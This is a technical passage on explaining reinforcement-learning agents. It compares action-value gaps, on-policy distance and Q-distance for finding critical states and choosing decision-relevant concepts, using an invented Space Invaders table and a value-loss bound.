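Some methods look for important moments without a reference state. For example, a policy summary shows a person a selection of an agent's behaviour, which according to Saulières can consist of short sequences or critical states. One way to choose the states is by the gap between the highest and lowest action values,

maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The larger the gap in expected reward between the agent's best and worst next actions, the more reward it could lose by choosing badly. A gap of zero means the agent expects the same reward whatever it does next.

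Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from human-readable concepts, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. A concept is *decision-relevant* if an agent without it would confuse states that need different actions. To choose concepts, they measure the *Q-distance* between states,

D(s, t) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)|,

and pick a limited set that leaves as little of this distance as possible between states that look identical in terms of the chosen concepts. The set must also separate most pairs of states in which the original agent acts differently.

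The table below uses invented examples to show how these measures can disagree. Each row compares an ordinary moment of Space Invaders with one that differs only as described. In the ordinary moment, the cannon is on its last life and every action has a value of 6. The gap is for the changed moment.

| Difference | On-policy distance | Gap between action values | Q-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shot in flight is certain to bring an extra reward of 1 on the next move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
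| A laser bolt will hit the cannon unless it moves, and the agent moves at no cost | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A laser bolt will hit the cannon whatever the agent does | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| An immediate reward of 1 comes one step later, whatever the agent does | 1.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

The avoidable bolt matters most to someone looking for critical decisions. Because the agent dodges the bolt, the on-policy distance is zero, and an exact profile shows no change from any reference state. The gap is a better guide, but it depends on the estimated value of an action that a well-trained agent hardly ever takes, and that estimate may be unreliable.

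In the other three rows, no choice makes any difference, so the gap is zero, but the distance is still positive because it measures rewards rather than decisions. Q-distance falls between the two: it detects the avoidable bolt and is largely insensitive to the small delay, but it also counts changes that affect all actions equally.

Raman and colleagues tested their method by training new agents that could use only the selected concepts, a quarter of those available. In four of five environments, when the concepts were perfectly accurate, these agents did better than agents given concepts chosen by three simpler methods. The exception was Pong, where the method had 228 concepts to choose from. If no two states with the same chosen concepts have a Q-distance above ε, the best policy that uses those concepts is guaranteed to lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε.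 If rewards are between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005.

These results show which concepts are useful to a new agent, not which the original agent represents. Someone also has to supply the list of candidate concepts, and the method cannot find an event missing from it. A distance profile needs no such list, so it can suggest new events for the researcher to define and test on other recordings.
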